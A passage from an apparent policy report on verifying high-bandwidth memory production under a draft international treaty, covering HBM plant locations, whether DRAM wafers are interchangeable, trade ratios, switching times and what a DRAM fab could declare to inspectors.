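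Samsung broke ground on the new Onyang plant on 12 November 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics breaks ground on new HBM packaging facility in Asan* (2026). When the company and the city of Asan signed an agreement in July, they expected construction to begin in October, as 이 (2026) reported in *삼성·아산, 3대 메가프로젝트 첫 발*. By August the press expected it to begin in September, because the authorities had approved the project a month early.

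Construction began late, but Samsung has moved the opening forward by about a year, to June 2028. CNA's *South Korea's Lee says Samsung chip packaging expansion to spur $30 billion* gives the same date, citing Samsung's presentation at the ceremony. 조's *AI 거품론에도 HBM 공급 빠듯…삼성, 온양에 46조 투자 속도전*, published on the day of the ceremony, still gives May 2029, the date in the July agreement. That date is probably outdated, though it could be when mass production starts, while June 2028 is when the line first operates.

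Samsung's new building at Onyang, line 5, will have about 31,000 square metres of cleanroom and handle only HBM. The rest of the campus has assembled and tested conventional chips since 1991. A single total for Onyang would mix HBM with conventional chips, so Samsung should declare line 5 as a separate plant.

Samsung can also supply more of the stack itself than its competitors. *SK하이닉스 'ICE·TSMC 협력' vs 삼성 '원스톱·빛'…패키징 격돌* (권, 2026) reports that Samsung advertised its own core dies, base dies and packaging as a single service at a trade fair in August. All the Samsung memory and packaging sites in the table are in South Korea, so South Korea would probably declare Samsung's HBM whichever stage is chosen.

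### Micron

As of January 2025, Micron designed HBM and developed the process in the United States, fabricated the memory in Japan, and packaged and tested it in Taiwan (Lim 2025, *Singapore slots itself into the HBM supply chain*, Fortune). Its wafers therefore already crossed a border between fabrication and stacking.

Since then Micron has begun adding plants for both stages. Its Singapore plant will package HBM beside existing fabs that make flash. When Micron broke ground there in January 2025, it planned to begin operations in 2026 and expand substantially in 2027. By May 2026 the company expected the plant to start contributing to production in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Inside Micron's $1 Trillion Market Cap Leap* (2026). The plant will add to Micron's continuing HBM work in Taiwan. Micron has large plants in Taichung, but neither Lim nor TrendForce names the Taiwanese site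 that stacks HBM.

Taiwan may soon contribute wafers too. Micron bought a fab at Tongluo from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC and expects meaningful DRAM output from it in the second half of 2027. Micron also planned to start building a twin fab next door in the summer of 2026. TrendForce doesn't say whether either fab will make core dies for HBM.

In Japan, Micron plans to construct a new building at its Hiroshima site and ship HBM from it starting around 2028. TrendForce's *Micron to Build a New Memory Chip Plant in Japan* (2025) adds that Japan's industry ministry would contribute up to 500 billion yen of the roughly 1.5 trillion yen cost. By May 2026 Micron had not formally confirmed the project, but a local broadcaster had found crews preparing about 9.5 hectares on the western side of the plant.

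Micron's Idaho site could eventually handle both wafer fabrication and HBM packaging. The company expects the first wafers from one new fab there in mid-2027 and from a second in late 2028, and it plans to bring HBM packaging to the United States after completing the second. Its other American fabs matter less for now because the one in Manassas, Virginia, makes older types of DRAM, and Micron doesn't expect production in New York before 2030.

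### China

CXMT is China's leading DRAM manufacturer. AI Frontiers reported in February 2026 that CXMT was making second-generation HBM, comparable to what South Korean firms first produced in 2016. It was also reportedly developing HBM3, which would put it three or four years behind the leaders. Huawei has announced its own HBM for its AI accelerators. According to AI Frontiers, CXMT might fabricate it, or Huawei might do so with collaborators.

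It is less clear where Chinese firms stack these dies. AI Frontiers names no packaging partner for CXMT and doesn't say whether CXMT forms the vias itself. If a separate packaging company does the stacking, a rule that covered only stacking plants would apply to that company but not to CXMT.

AI Frontiers estimates that Chinese manufacturers could make about 7 million HBM "dies" in 2026, mostly HBM3, and calls such figures highly uncertain. It says this is enough for about 600,000 accelerators, with eight stacks in each and a packaging yield of 70 percent. But that result follows only if "dies" means stacks:

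**7,000,000 ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 612,000 accelerators**

If the 7 million were single core dies, they would fill at most 875,000 stacks of eight, enough for only about 77,000 accelerators, or about 51,000 with stacks of twelve. AI Frontiers must therefore have meant stacks, but the slip shows how much a declaration could mislead if it left the unit unclear. Another reason the estimate may be too high is that it relies mostly on HBM3, which CXMT was still developing when the article appeared.

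According to AI Frontiers, Chinese companies supplemented domestic output by stockpiling about 13 million stacks from Samsung before American export controls took effect in December 2024. That is nearly twice the estimated domestic production for 2026, and would supply about 1.6 million Huawei accelerators if none failed in packaging, or about 1.1 million at a 70 percent yield. A declaration of production would omit this stockpile, whichever stage the parties chose.

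### Construction times and advance warning

Many of the plants in the table are still under construction, and these matter for the third purpose of a declaration, which is to warn of a build-up after a state withdraws. Samsung has allowed about 19 months from groundbreaking at Onyang to the start of the line. SK hynix has allowed about 22 months from groundbreaking at P&T7 to the start of wafer-level packaging. For M15X, a DRAM fab, it planned to start construction at the end of April 2024 and expected mass production by February 2026, also about 22 months. According to TrendForce's August article, a new fab typically takes more than three years from the start of construction to the first wafer shipments.

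All of these periods are longer than the 12 months' notice that the draft treaty requires. A state that broke ground on the day it gave notice would probably have no output from the new plant when it left the treaty, but a state that began a year earlier could have the plant running within months of leaving. The other parties would therefore learn more if states declared HBM plants from groundbreaking onward, including the steps each plant will perform and its expected opening date.

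Expansion inside existing buildings is harder to detect early. Samsung put packaging lines into a building leased from a display company at Cheonan and is adding DRAM equipment to idle cleanrooms at Hwaseong. Satellite images would show no new foundations in either case. Permits may not give much notice either. At Onyang, the city of Asan cut the time from application to groundbreaking from the usual 10 to 12 months to a planned three.

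### Which state declares

Under the draft treaty, inspectors monitor facilities, so the natural party to declare a plant is the state where it stands. For Micron, and later for part of SK hynix's output, that state changes with the stage:

| Production route | DRAM wafers | Finished stacks |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | South Korea | South Korea |
| SK hynix, Korean packaging | South Korea | South Korea |
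| SK hynix, Indiana packaging from 2029 | South Korea | United States |
| Micron, as Lim described it in 2025 | Japan | Taiwan |
| Micron, with Singapore packaging | Japan, possibly others | Singapore |
| Micron, if Idaho does both | United States | United States |
| CXMT | China | Probably China |

Japan would have to declare Micron's HBM if the annex counted wafers but, on these accounts, would have nothing to declare if it counted finished stacks. The reverse would be true for Singapore. The choice of stage therefore affects which governments must accept inspectors, as well as what the inspectors count.

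Counting stacks instead of wafers would move all of the Indiana plant's future output from South Korea's declaration to the American one. SK hynix puts the plant's capacity at several hundred thousand wafers a year. If that means 300,000 wafers of core dies, the plant would finish about 8 million stacks a year at the 26.7 stacks per wafer in the earlier example, enough for a million accelerators.

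SK hynix must fill the vias before the wafers leave Korea, but it could expose the vias in either country. If the annex counted wafers at the via stage without naming one of those steps, each government could argue that the other should declare the wafers.

A coalition led by Washington and Beijing would need some special arrangement before anyone could declare the plants in Taiwan, because China claims the island and most governments don't recognise it as a state. Today this matters most for counting finished stacks, because Micron stacks its HBM there. If the Tongluo fabs later make core dies, it will also matter for counting wafers. A rule that included base dies would extend the problem to SK hynix's HBM4, because TSMC makes its base wafers, most likely in Taiwan.

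According to these sources, none of the three large makers yet produces HBM in the United States or China. Until the Idaho and Indiana plants open, an agreement between those two countries alone would cover CXMT's output and little else. South Korea would have to join under any definition, because the two Korean firms have both fabs and stacking lines there.

### Campuses that combine several stages

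Wafers that cross a border usually leave customs records in two countries, which an inspector can compare, but a transfer between neighbouring buildings may appear only in the company's own production system. SK hynix is moving towards transfers of this second kind at Cheongju. It considered sites in several countries for P&T7 and chose Cheongju partly for access to front-end production, according to Digital Today, and it intends to link the plant closely with M15X.

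By 2028 Cheongju should therefore have flash fabs, a DRAM fab, via lines and at least three packaging and test plants. This could help inspectors, because one team could follow a batch from blank wafer to finished stack without leaving the city. But the company would have less need to record a formal shipment at each stage. If the parties wanted separate figures for DRAM wafers, wafers with vias and stacks, they would have to agree on the machine or doorway where each count takes place.

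The annex should also cover any building in which a company performs one of the listed operations, whatever the plant's main product. A list of "DRAM fabs and packaging plants" would include M15X and P&T7 but leave out M15, the flash fab, which is the only plant in the table with publicly reported through-silicon-via capacity.

Company and press labels are also unreliable guides to what a plant does. Purdue University, whose research park will house the Indiana plant, calls it a "fab" in *SK hynix breaks ground on $4 billion advanced packaging production facility*, although it will fabricate no DRAM. TrendForce uses "HBM fab" for Onyang, which will package dies from other sites. Press accounts also call the planned Hiroshima building an HBM factory, but it will clearly do front-end work, because Micron intends to install extreme ultraviolet lithography machines there, which print the finest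 circuit patterns. If negotiators took "fabrication of HBM" in Article VI to mean whatever the industry calls an HBM fab, they would count wafers at one plant and stacks at another.

Samsung plans to make still more products together at P5, its next complex at Pyeongtaek: DRAM for HBM, other high-end DRAM, flash, and logic chips for outside customers. It has asked for permission to stack the fabs three high, with up to six cleanrooms in a building. P5 might also make base dies, if Samsung assigns that work to the logic lines. A total for wafers entering P5 would combine all these products, so an inspector could tell how much of the work was for HBM only if Samsung reported each production line separately.

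## How far DRAM wafers are interchangeable

A count of HBM wafers would mean little if the maker could later sell them as ordinary memory, or turn ordinary wafers into HBM. Analysts often call DRAM wafers fungible, which means that one can take the place of another. That could be any of three claims:

- A fab can make either product with the same tools.
- A fab can switch a wafer to the other product after production has begun.
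- A company can sell a finished wafer as either product.

The claim about tools is mostly true. The claims about started and finished wafers are false, except for some choices between kinds of HBM.

Yohandi's investment essay *The Memory Misread* conflates these claims. Yohandi notes that HBM and ordinary DRAM share a manufacturing process and that companies can assign wafer starts to whichever product pays more, then concludes that to make DRAM instead of HBM, "you just... don't stack". If that were right, a state could declare 50,000 wafers for HBM, leave them unstacked and truthfully report that they had become laptop memory.

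### Tools that make both products

Chipmakers call each generation of their manufacturing process a node. Recent DRAM nodes, from oldest to newest, are 1y, 1z, 1-alpha, 1-beta and 1-gamma. Samsung writes the last three as 1a, 1b and 1c.

A line running Micron's 1-beta node can make ordinary memory and two generations of HBM. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q3 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the company uses 1-beta and 1-gamma for DDR5, current low-power phone memory and HBM. It makes the older DDR4 mostly on 1-alpha. TechInsights' teardown *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* identifies the twelve DRAM dies in a Micron HBM3E stack as 1-beta, and Micron makes its HBM4 core dies on the same node.

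Micron also told investors that its 1-beta capacity would support HBM growth in 2026 as more of its other products moved to 1-gamma (*Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, 2025). This company statement about its own fabs is the best evidence that a maker can use the same front-end capacity for either HBM or other DRAM.

But converting a line from DDR5 to HBM is harder than the reverse, because the maker needs enough through-silicon-via tools for the extra wafers. Patel and colleagues call these tools the main bottleneck in such conversions. A maker that converts a line from HBM to DDR5 can leave its via tools idle.

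### The point at which a wafer becomes HBM

A fab prints each layer of a circuit through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. Published measurements show that HBM core dies and DDR5 dies differ in size and layout, so they cannot share a full set of masks.

TechInsights' *Industry-leading DDR5 Technology* gives the areas of early 16-gigabit DDR5 dies from the three large makers as 66 square millimetres for Micron, 74 for Samsung and 75 for SK hynix. SK hynix's 16-gigabit HBM3 die is about 100 square millimetres, a third larger than its DDR5 die, so wafers for the two products have different die grids from the first patterned layer onward.

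Designers also have to plan the circuits around the vias. Patel and colleagues report that SK hynix spread the power vias all around its HBM3E die instead of keeping them in two banks, which raised their number almost sixfold. A fab could not add these vias to a DDR5 die without redesigning the die.

The memory arrays and interfaces differ as well. ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that an HBM3E die has 128 banks (sections of memory that can work separately) and an HBM4 die has 256. A DDR5 die has at most 32. An HBM core die relies on the base die to communicate with the processor, while a DDR5 die drives the wires of a memory module itself. An HBM core die taken off the line before stacking therefore has the wrong connections for a laptop or server module and lacks the base die it needs to communicate with a processor.

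Wafers for top dies often have no vias, but they still carry the HBM design and work only as part of a stack. This contradicts Yohandi's claim that omitting the vias and the remaining steps turns an HBM wafer into ordinary DRAM.

A wafer becomes committed to HBM when the fab prints the first layer specific to the HBM die. This happens early, probably within the first days or weeks of a production run that lasts months. Until then, the wafer has received at most the treatments that HBM and other DRAM share, and the fab could still use it for either. Afterwards, a maker that no longer wants the HBM can finish the wafer and store the dies, or scrap the wafer.

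Makers can still choose between kinds of HBM after that. They decide at the via step whether a wafer will supply top dies, but they can wait until thinning to choose the stack height. Micron's 8-high and 12-high HBM3E stacks hold 24 and 36 gigabytes, so both use 24-gigabit dies, and Micron could probably switch a finished wafer from one product to the other. A state could therefore reasonably revise its declaration of how many 8-high and 12-high stacks it expects from a batch, but it could not truthfully reclassify the batch as DDR5.

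A state that planned to cheat might design a die with both an ordinary DRAM interface and a high-bandwidth memory interface. This would waste area on every ordinary chip it sold, and anyone who opened one could see the unused areas for through-silicon vias.

Yohandi is right about wafers not yet started. If a company expects its stacking lines to be full in six months, it can start fewer HBM wafers and more DDR5 wafers today. It has to decide before patterning the first layer, so it cannot wait to see which wafers the stacking line has room for.

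### The trade ratio

A wafer of HBM yields far fewer bits than a wafer of DDR5. Micron expresses the difference as a trade ratio, the number of wafers needed to make a given number of bits as HBM divided by the number needed to make them as DDR5. According to Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2024 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2024), the industry-wide ratio is about three for HBM3E and DDR5 made on the same node. Micron expected a higher ratio for HBM4.

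Micron has repeated this figure with little change. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, said "nearly three times" in reply to an analyst on the same call, according to the transcript at Insider Monkey. In December 2025, Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) gave a ratio of three to one and added that it rises with each later generation. In May 2026, Micron's head of operations, Manish Bhatia, put it at more than three, according to Otto's *Micron* (2026). TechInsights' *The Critical Role of High-Bandwidth Memory in Next-Gen AI Datacentre Networking* (2026) gives a range of roughly three to four.

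When SK hynix announced the M15X fab in 2024, it said that HBM requires at least twice the capacity of general DRAM for the same production. This is lower than Micron's figure of three but consistent with it, because SK hynix gave a minimum. SK hynix also compared HBM with general DRAM, without specifying DDR5 or the same node.

The ratio depends mainly on how many bits fit on each wafer and how many of them end up in a product that works:

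**trade ratio ≈ (DDR5 bits per mm² ÷ HBM bits per mm²) × (DDR5 yield ÷ HBM yield)**

Here the HBM yield is the share of core dies that end up in working stacks. TrendForce's estimate of die sizes gives a density term of about 1.4, and the midpoint of its range for 2024 HBM yields is 55 percent. Assuming a DDR5 yield of 90 percent, the yield term is 0.90 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.64. Multiplying the two terms gives about 2.3.

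The ratio of 2.3 is above SK hynix's minimum but well below Micron's three. Base dies could explain some of the gap, because those for HBM3E also come from DRAM wafers but add no memory. Counting one base die for every eight core dies would raise the ratio to about 2.6, though Micron does not specify whether it counts them. The density gap may also be larger than TrendForce estimates. Patel and colleagues compare SK hynix's HBM3 with a DDR4 die that is 85 percent denser, and a density term of 1.85 would bring the ratio to about 3.0. This is only a rough check, because DDR4 is an older kind of memory.

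The ratio depends on yield, which can change quickly. If the HBM yield rose from 55 to 64 percent, the first estimate would fall from 2.3 to about 2.0, even if the die design stayed the same. Patel and colleagues thought in 2025 that Samsung's HBM yields were lower than its rivals', so its ratio was probably higher, despite Mehrotra's remark that a ratio of three is common across the industry. An inspectorate that used one fixed ratio for every maker would overestimate the HBM output of some and underestimate that of others.

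HBM4 has a higher ratio partly because its dies are larger, which TrendForce attributes to the greater number of data connections. TrendForce adds that via yield becomes a critical bottleneck as stacks grow to 12 or 16 layers. Micron cites higher performance and more complex packaging as reasons for the higher ratio.

Micron's definition compares products on the same node, but makers often move ordinary memory to a new node first. Micron puts 30 percent more bits in a given area on 1-gamma than on 1-beta. If the ratio is three when both products are on 1-beta, HBM on 1-beta takes about 3.9 times as many wafers per bit as DDR5 on 1-gamma, assuming DDR5 yields are equal on both nodes. This may be one reason published ratios differ. Micron plans to move HBM to 1-gamma with HBM4E in 2027, according to Otto, which would narrow the gap again.

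### Converting DDR5 bits to HBM bits

When a maker moves wafers from DDR5 to HBM, the ratio gives the new output:

**HBM bits gained = DDR5 bits given up ÷ trade ratio**

Suppose a fab gets 2,880 gigabytes of working DDR5 from each wafer (an illustrative figure) and moves 10,000 wafers a month from DDR5 to HBM3E. Each month it loses 28.8 million gigabytes of DDR5 and, at a trade ratio of three, gains 9.6 million gigabytes of HBM3E. That is about 267,000 stacks of 36 gigabytes, enough for about 33,000 accelerators with eight stacks each.

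The same wafers would supply 50,000 accelerators at a ratio of two, SK hynix's minimum, but 25,000 at a ratio of four, the top of TechInsights' range. Someone who knew exactly how many wafers a state had moved could therefore be wrong by a factor of two about the number of accelerators, unless the state also declared its die sizes and yields.

The ratio applies to a maker's output over months and does not imply that a particular wafer can be converted. A maker that moves a wafer start from HBM to DDR5 gets three times as many bits from it.

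### Reported moves back to ordinary DRAM

In late 2025 and 2026, ordinary DRAM became so profitable that makers had a reason to shift capacity away from HBM. Yohandi explains that HBM is sold at prices fixed in long contracts, while ordinary DRAM prices change often and rise quickly in a shortage. According to the same essay, by mid-2026 the operating margin on ordinary DRAM was more than 15 percentage points higher than on HBM. The press reported a shift at Samsung and SK hynix, but neither report cites a company announcement.

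Around the end of 2025, TweakTown's *Samsung shifts focus from HBM to DDR5 modules* relayed a report by the trade publication DigiTimes, which TweakTown had seen through an analyst's post on X. According to the report, Samsung would move 30 to 40 percent of its capacity on the 1a node to 1b or 1c, mainly 1c. This would free about 80,000 wafers a month for DDR5 and other general-purpose memory. The stated reason was that Samsung was charging about 450 dollars for a 64-gigabyte server module, at a gross margin of over 75 percent, while cutting its HBM prices to win customers.

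If all 80,000 wafers had been used for HBM, at the 26.7 stacks per wafer in the earlier example, the shift would have cut output by about 2.1 million stacks a month, enough for 267,000 accelerators. The real number was probably much lower, because fabs also use 1a for other products. TweakTown does not break down what those wafers were used for before the shift.

The report is also weak evidence of fast switching, because Samsung would be changing the node as well as the product, which means replacing or adjusting equipment. Such a change may also reduce the number of wafers a fab can process. Micron said in 2024 that it had reused tools from older nodes to equip newer ones, and that it expected its DRAM wafer capacity at the end of that fiscal year to be at least a tenth below its 2022 peak. A fab can thus declare fewer wafer starts after a node conversion and still produce more bits.

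According to a June 2026 report, SK hynix was delaying the conversion of some HBM3E lines to HBM4 so that it could respond better to demand for ordinary DRAM. The report, Mujtaba's *After Earning Major Profits From HBM, SK Hynix Now Plans To Prioritize*, relays an article in the Korean business newspaper Chosun Biz, which relies on unnamed industry sources.

According to Mujtaba's headline, SK hynix will prioritise DDR5, but the reported step is only a delay in converting lines to HBM4, and those lines may go on making HBM3E. The delay could still help DDR5 output indirectly. HBM4 takes more wafers per bit than HBM3E, so a company that supplies more of its HBM as HBM3E has more wafers left for other products. It can also avoid taking lines out of service for the conversion.

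SK hynix could make such a decision within weeks because it only had to postpone a plan. We can't infer from this how quickly it could convert a working HBM line to DDR5. Both episodes show that price can affect HBM output even when demand for accelerators is high, so a fall in a state's declared HBM output may have an innocent commercial explanation.

### Obstacles to a switch

For many fabs, the process node is the first constraint on making HBM. A line that makes DDR4 on 1-alpha cannot make Micron's HBM4, which needs 1-beta, but it might still make an older generation of HBM. CXMT produces HBM2-class memory with older technology, and a state that had left the treaty might accept slower memory if it could get enough of it. An annex should therefore not exempt a fab merely because its node is too old for the latest HBM.

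A company that already makes both HBM and ordinary DRAM on a node has masks for each, so masks are a minor obstacle to switching between them. A DRAM maker without an HBM design would have to develop one, build test stacks and correct the faults. That could take years, as CXMT's lag behind the leading makers suggests.

Customers also test new memory before they buy it in volume. Micron had sent HBM4 samples to several customers by June 2025, and Otto reports that shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform began in March 2026, at least nine months later. Micron's 12-high HBM3E took longer. In MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Q2 2024 Earnings Report* (2024), Mehrotra says that customers received samples in March 2024, and Micron did not expect shipments to overtake those of the earlier version until the summer of 2025. Some of this time went into raising yields and waiting for customers' own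 products, so these periods are upper limits on the testing time.

Qualification would slow a new design or a new fab more than a larger order for a stack that customers already accept. A government in a hurry could also shorten qualification. If it controlled both the memory maker and the accelerator maker, it could build accelerators from untested stacks and throw away the ones that failed.

Contracts currently restrain companies from abandoning HBM. By December 2025 Micron had agreed prices and volumes for its entire 2026 HBM supply. Buyers of ordinary DRAM have also signed long-term commitments, according to TechInsights, so a maker may have committed wafers to both HBM and ordinary DRAM customers. But a government that wanted more HBM could order a company to break its contracts or offer to pay the damages.

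Downstream capacity is a harder limit. A fab can start any number of HBM wafers, but they become stacks only if the via, stacking and test lines have the capacity to process them. Otherwise the state accumulates unfinished wafers or core dies, which it could stack later if it built the lines.

### How long a switch takes

Makers don't publish switching times, so the table gives rough estimates based on TrendForce's production times for HBM and DDR5 and on dates in company statements. All the estimates assume that the maker already has a working design for the product.

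| Starting point | What the maker has to do | Time until finished product |
|---|---|---|
| Blank wafers, both products on the same node, spare via and stacking capacity | Change the schedule of wafer starts | 4 to 5 months for DDR5; 6 to 7 for HBM |
| Wafer with its first product-specific layer | Scrap it and start another | The same, plus the loss of the wafer |
| Finished wafer of HBM core dies, wanted as DDR5 | Not possible | Never |
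| Finished wafer of HBM core dies, wanted for a different stack height | Change the thinning and stacking | Weeks to a few months |
| DDR5 fab on a suitable node, without spare via tools | Install via tools, then start HBM wafers | About 10 months if tools are ready for delivery |
| Fab on an older node | Convert the node, then start wafers | 1 to 2 years |

The 10-month figure is four months to install tools plus six to make the first stacks. SK hynix planned to start mass production at M15X about four months after opening the first cleanroom there. A maker could save time by starting wafers before all the via tools were in place, since the fab forms the vias partway through processing. It would lose time if it had to wait for equipment.

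The estimate for older nodes draws on Micron's move to 1-gamma. The company shipped its first qualification samples of 1-gamma phone memory in the quarter ending around May 2025, and expected the node to supply most of its DRAM bits in the second half of 2026. Converting a single fab to a node the company has already mastered should be quicker, but the HBM would still take another two quarters to produce.

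These times are short enough to be a problem for an agreement with a 12-month notice period. Suppose a state starts 100,000 wafers a month on a suitable node, 20,000 of them for HBM, and has enough via and stacking capacity for 30,000. On the day it gives notice, it moves 10,000 monthly wafer starts from DDR5 to HBM. The first extra stacks appear after about six months. The state then makes 267,000 extra stacks a month, so it has about 1.6 million by the time it leaves, enough for 200,000 accelerators.

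If the other parties looked only at the fab's capacity, they would conclude that the state could move 80,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory instead of 10,000, and would overestimate the immediate danger eightfold. The higher figure would become more realistic only if the state added via and stacking tools during the notice period. To estimate the threat, the other parties would need to know the fab's node and product mix, and how much via and stacking capacity stood idle.

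## Declaring HBM at the DRAM wafer fab

A state could declare its HBM at the earliest stage, the fab that starts the DRAM wafers. The argument for counting there is that every stack needs DRAM wafers, and advanced DRAM fabs are few, large and slow to build. The number of wafers declared therefore sets an upper limit on how much HBM the state could make, and a rise in that number gives months of warning before HBM output increases. These claims are all roughly true, but a state that wanted to cheat could exploit the exceptions.

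### Every stack needs DRAM wafers

Every HBM stack needs core dies, which come only from DRAM wafers. If inspectors knew of every DRAM wafer in the world, they could calculate the maximum number of stacks those wafers could yield.

The limit is weaker for a single state, because wafers cross borders and can be stored for a long time. An American count of wafer starts would leave out the Korean wafers that SK hynix will stack in Indiana, and a Chinese count would leave out the stockpiled Samsung stacks. A state is limited by its own wafers plus its imports and stocks, so it would have to declare transfers of wafers and dies as well as wafer starts.

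A DRAM count also omits the base dies. *Samsung allocates more than half of 4nm foundry capacity to HBM4* (Wang 2026) reports that base dies took up an estimated 50 to 60 percent of Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity in August. The limit still holds, because a shortage of base dies can only push HBM output further below it. But an inspectorate that looked only at DRAM fabs would lose the base-die count as a useful second measure.

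### Advanced DRAM fabs are few and slow to build

A new fab is hard to hide and takes years to build. Lee (2026), in *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand*, reports that Samsung broke ground on its P5 fab at Pyeongtaek in November 2025, plans to spend 60 trillion won (about 41.5 billion dollars) on it, and expects to start operating it in 2028.

However, a company can add a lot of DRAM capacity without building a new fab. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung boosts Hwaseong DRAM capacity as it converts older NAND lines* that Samsung has closed an older flash fab at Hwaseong, moved the equipment out and begun expanding DRAM production there. General-purpose DRAM capacity is expected to rise about 15 percent by the end of 2026, according to the same article. Samsung designed its P4 fab at Pyeongtaek to make DRAM, flash and logic chips, then gave most of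 the space to DRAM, according to ZDNet Korea's *삼성전자, P4 최종 라인까지 설비 발주…HBM 양산 속도 '고삐'*.

P4 also shows how quickly this can happen. ZDNet Korea reports that Samsung ordered front-end tools for the last two of P4's four sections in late March 2026. Samsung expected the tools for one section to arrive from May or June and those for the other around November, and it expected to finish set-up in early 2027. A state could therefore order tools on the day it gave notice of withdrawal and have them running at about the time it left the treaty. The other parties would need to know about cleanroom space and tool orders to get a warning.

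Tool orders are currently an ambiguous signal because every memory company is buying, and an unusually large order would look like a response to the memory chip shortage. SEMI's *Demand-Driven Memory Chip Shortage and Recommended Federal Actions* (2026), a letter from the chip industry's trade association to the American government, projects that spending on DRAM equipment will grow 29 percent this year, to $37 billion.

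### An upper limit and an early warning

The main advantage of a limit based on wafers is that it holds even if the state lies about what the wafers are for. It can also be tight for a small producer. At 26.7 stacks per wafer, as in the earlier example, a state whose only DRAM fab starts 5,000 wafers a month can make at most about 134,000 stacks a month from them, enough for about 17,000 accelerators.

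For a large producer, the limit is too loose to be very useful on its own, because most DRAM wafers never become HBM. In CNA's *Samsung Electronics says HBM to account for nearly 30% of industry DRAM*, Samsung executive Kim Taewoo says that HBM takes about 20 percent of DRAM makers' wafer capacity and will take nearly 30 percent next year. Total DRAM wafer capacity is therefore about five times the capacity now used for HBM.

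The same forecast shows how the warning could fail. If HBM's share rose from 20 to 30 percent while total capacity stayed constant, the number of wafers for HBM would grow by half, but the declared total of wafer starts would not change. Because production takes a long time, the fab is a good place to look for early signs of an increase, but only if the inspector knows which product is on the wafer.

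### Three possible entries on the form

The annex could ask a fab for any of three figures.

**Total DRAM wafer starts** give only an upper limit on HBM production. This is the least sensitive entry because outsiders already estimate the total, though rivals would still value an exact monthly figure for predicting DRAM supply and prices. An inspector could check the figure against the fab's production software, which tracks each box of wafers, and against purchases of blank wafers. Purchases would not match starts exactly, because fabs use some blanks only to test machines.

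Declaring **wafer starts on nodes capable of HBM** would show how many wafers a state could move to HBM without converting a line to another node. It would also reveal how fast a company is adopting its newest process, which affects its costs. An inspector would need the production records and a few sampled wafers to check the figure, since a laboratory can usually identify the node from the size and spacing of the memory cells.

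The difficulty is deciding which nodes to list. TrendForce reports that Samsung uses 1c DRAM for HBM4 and SK hynix uses 1b. SK hynix will use 1c for HBM4E. If the annex listed only 1c, it would miss all of SK hynix's HBM4 and count wafers that the company uses for ordinary memory. If it listed every node on which anyone has made HBM, the figure would approach total wafer starts. The inspectorate would have to revise the list with each generation, and until it did, a state could make HBM on an unlisted node.

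**Wafer starts of HBM core-die products** is the only one of the three entries that measures HBM. It would also reveal the most, because it shows a company's HBM supply half a year ahead, when the company may still be negotiating prices with Nvidia. The company would presumably insist that the inspectorate keep the figure confidential.

The core-die figure is also the easiest to falsify, as the operator only has to give an HBM design the name of an ordinary product. An inspector could look for this in three places:

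- **Production-system records** show the product code, the route through the fab and the dates for each batch. HBM batches should pass through via etching and copper filling, except perhaps those for top dies.
- **Mask sets** are harder to disguise, because a lithography machine can print a layer only if the operator loads the mask for it. A tamper-proof log of mask changes would give a count that did not depend on product names.
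- **Sampled wafers** show whether the names are true. The inspector would measure the die and look for the areas reserved for vias.

A mask carries part of the circuit design, so a company would resist handing over the full pattern. The inspector may need only the outline of the die and the position of the via areas. Anyone can measure these on a chip already on sale, but they would still be secret for an unreleased product.

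### Samsung's 1c capacity

In November 2025 the Korean publication ETNews reported that Samsung planned to have capacity for 200,000 wafers a month of 1c DRAM by the end of 2026. Samsung would reach 60,000 by the end of 2025, add 80,000 by the second quarter of 2026 and add another 60,000 in the fourth. These were targets for installing equipment, so wafer starts would follow. TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 200K 1c DRAM Wafers/Month by 2026* (2025) relays the report, which put the company's total DRAM output at 650,000 to 700,000 wafers a month.

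Samsung now seems to be behind that plan. In April, ZDNet Korea put Samsung's 1c capacity for 2026 at 130,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, about what the plan required by the second quarter.

Samsung's HBM capacity was 170,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and the company aimed for about 250,000 a month by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Plans 50% HBM Capacity Surge in 2026, Spotlight on HBM4* (2025), which again relays ETNews. The table converts each figure into stacks at 26.7 per wafer, on the assumption that every wafer becomes HBM.

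| Figure for Samsung | Wafers a month | Stacks a month if all became HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Total DRAM output, late 2025 | 650,000–700,000 | 17.4–18.7 million |
| 1c capacity planned for end of 2026 | 200,000 | 5.3 million |
| 1c capacity for 2026, April estimate | 130,000–140,000 | 3.5–3.7 million |
| HBM capacity, end of 2025 | 170,000 | 4.5 million |
| HBM capacity planned for end of 2026 | 250,000 | 6.7 million |

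An inspector who used the planned 1c capacity to estimate HBM4 production would probably overestimate it. Lee quotes a forecast by the brokerage KB Securities that HBM4 would make up roughly half of Samsung's HBM shipments in 2026. If half of the planned 250,000 HBM wafers were for HBM4, that would be 125,000 wafers, and the 1c figure would be 60 percent too high. HBM4's true share of wafers is probably somewhat above half, because it takes more wafers per bit. The 1c capacity not used for HBM4 would be free for products such as DDR5.

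Yet 200,000 is less than the 250,000 wafers planned for HBM of all kinds, because Samsung makes older HBM on other nodes. So the 1c figure could be too high for HBM4 and too low for HBM as a whole. It would be a safe upper limit only for products that need 1c.

Even HBM capacity overstates output. KB Securities expected Samsung to ship 11.2 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, which is 1.4 billion gigabytes, or about 39 million stacks of 36 gigabytes. Those stacks would come mostly from wafers started between mid-2025 and mid-2026. The forecast works out to about 19 stacks per wafer of capacity at 170,000 wafers a month, or about 15 at 210,000, the midpoint between the old capacity and the new target. Both figures are well below the example's 26.7, so either Samsung's yields were lower or some of the capacity stood idle. TrendForce reported that Samsung's output had lagged behind its capacity,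 which supports the second explanation at least in part.

### Misreporting the product mix

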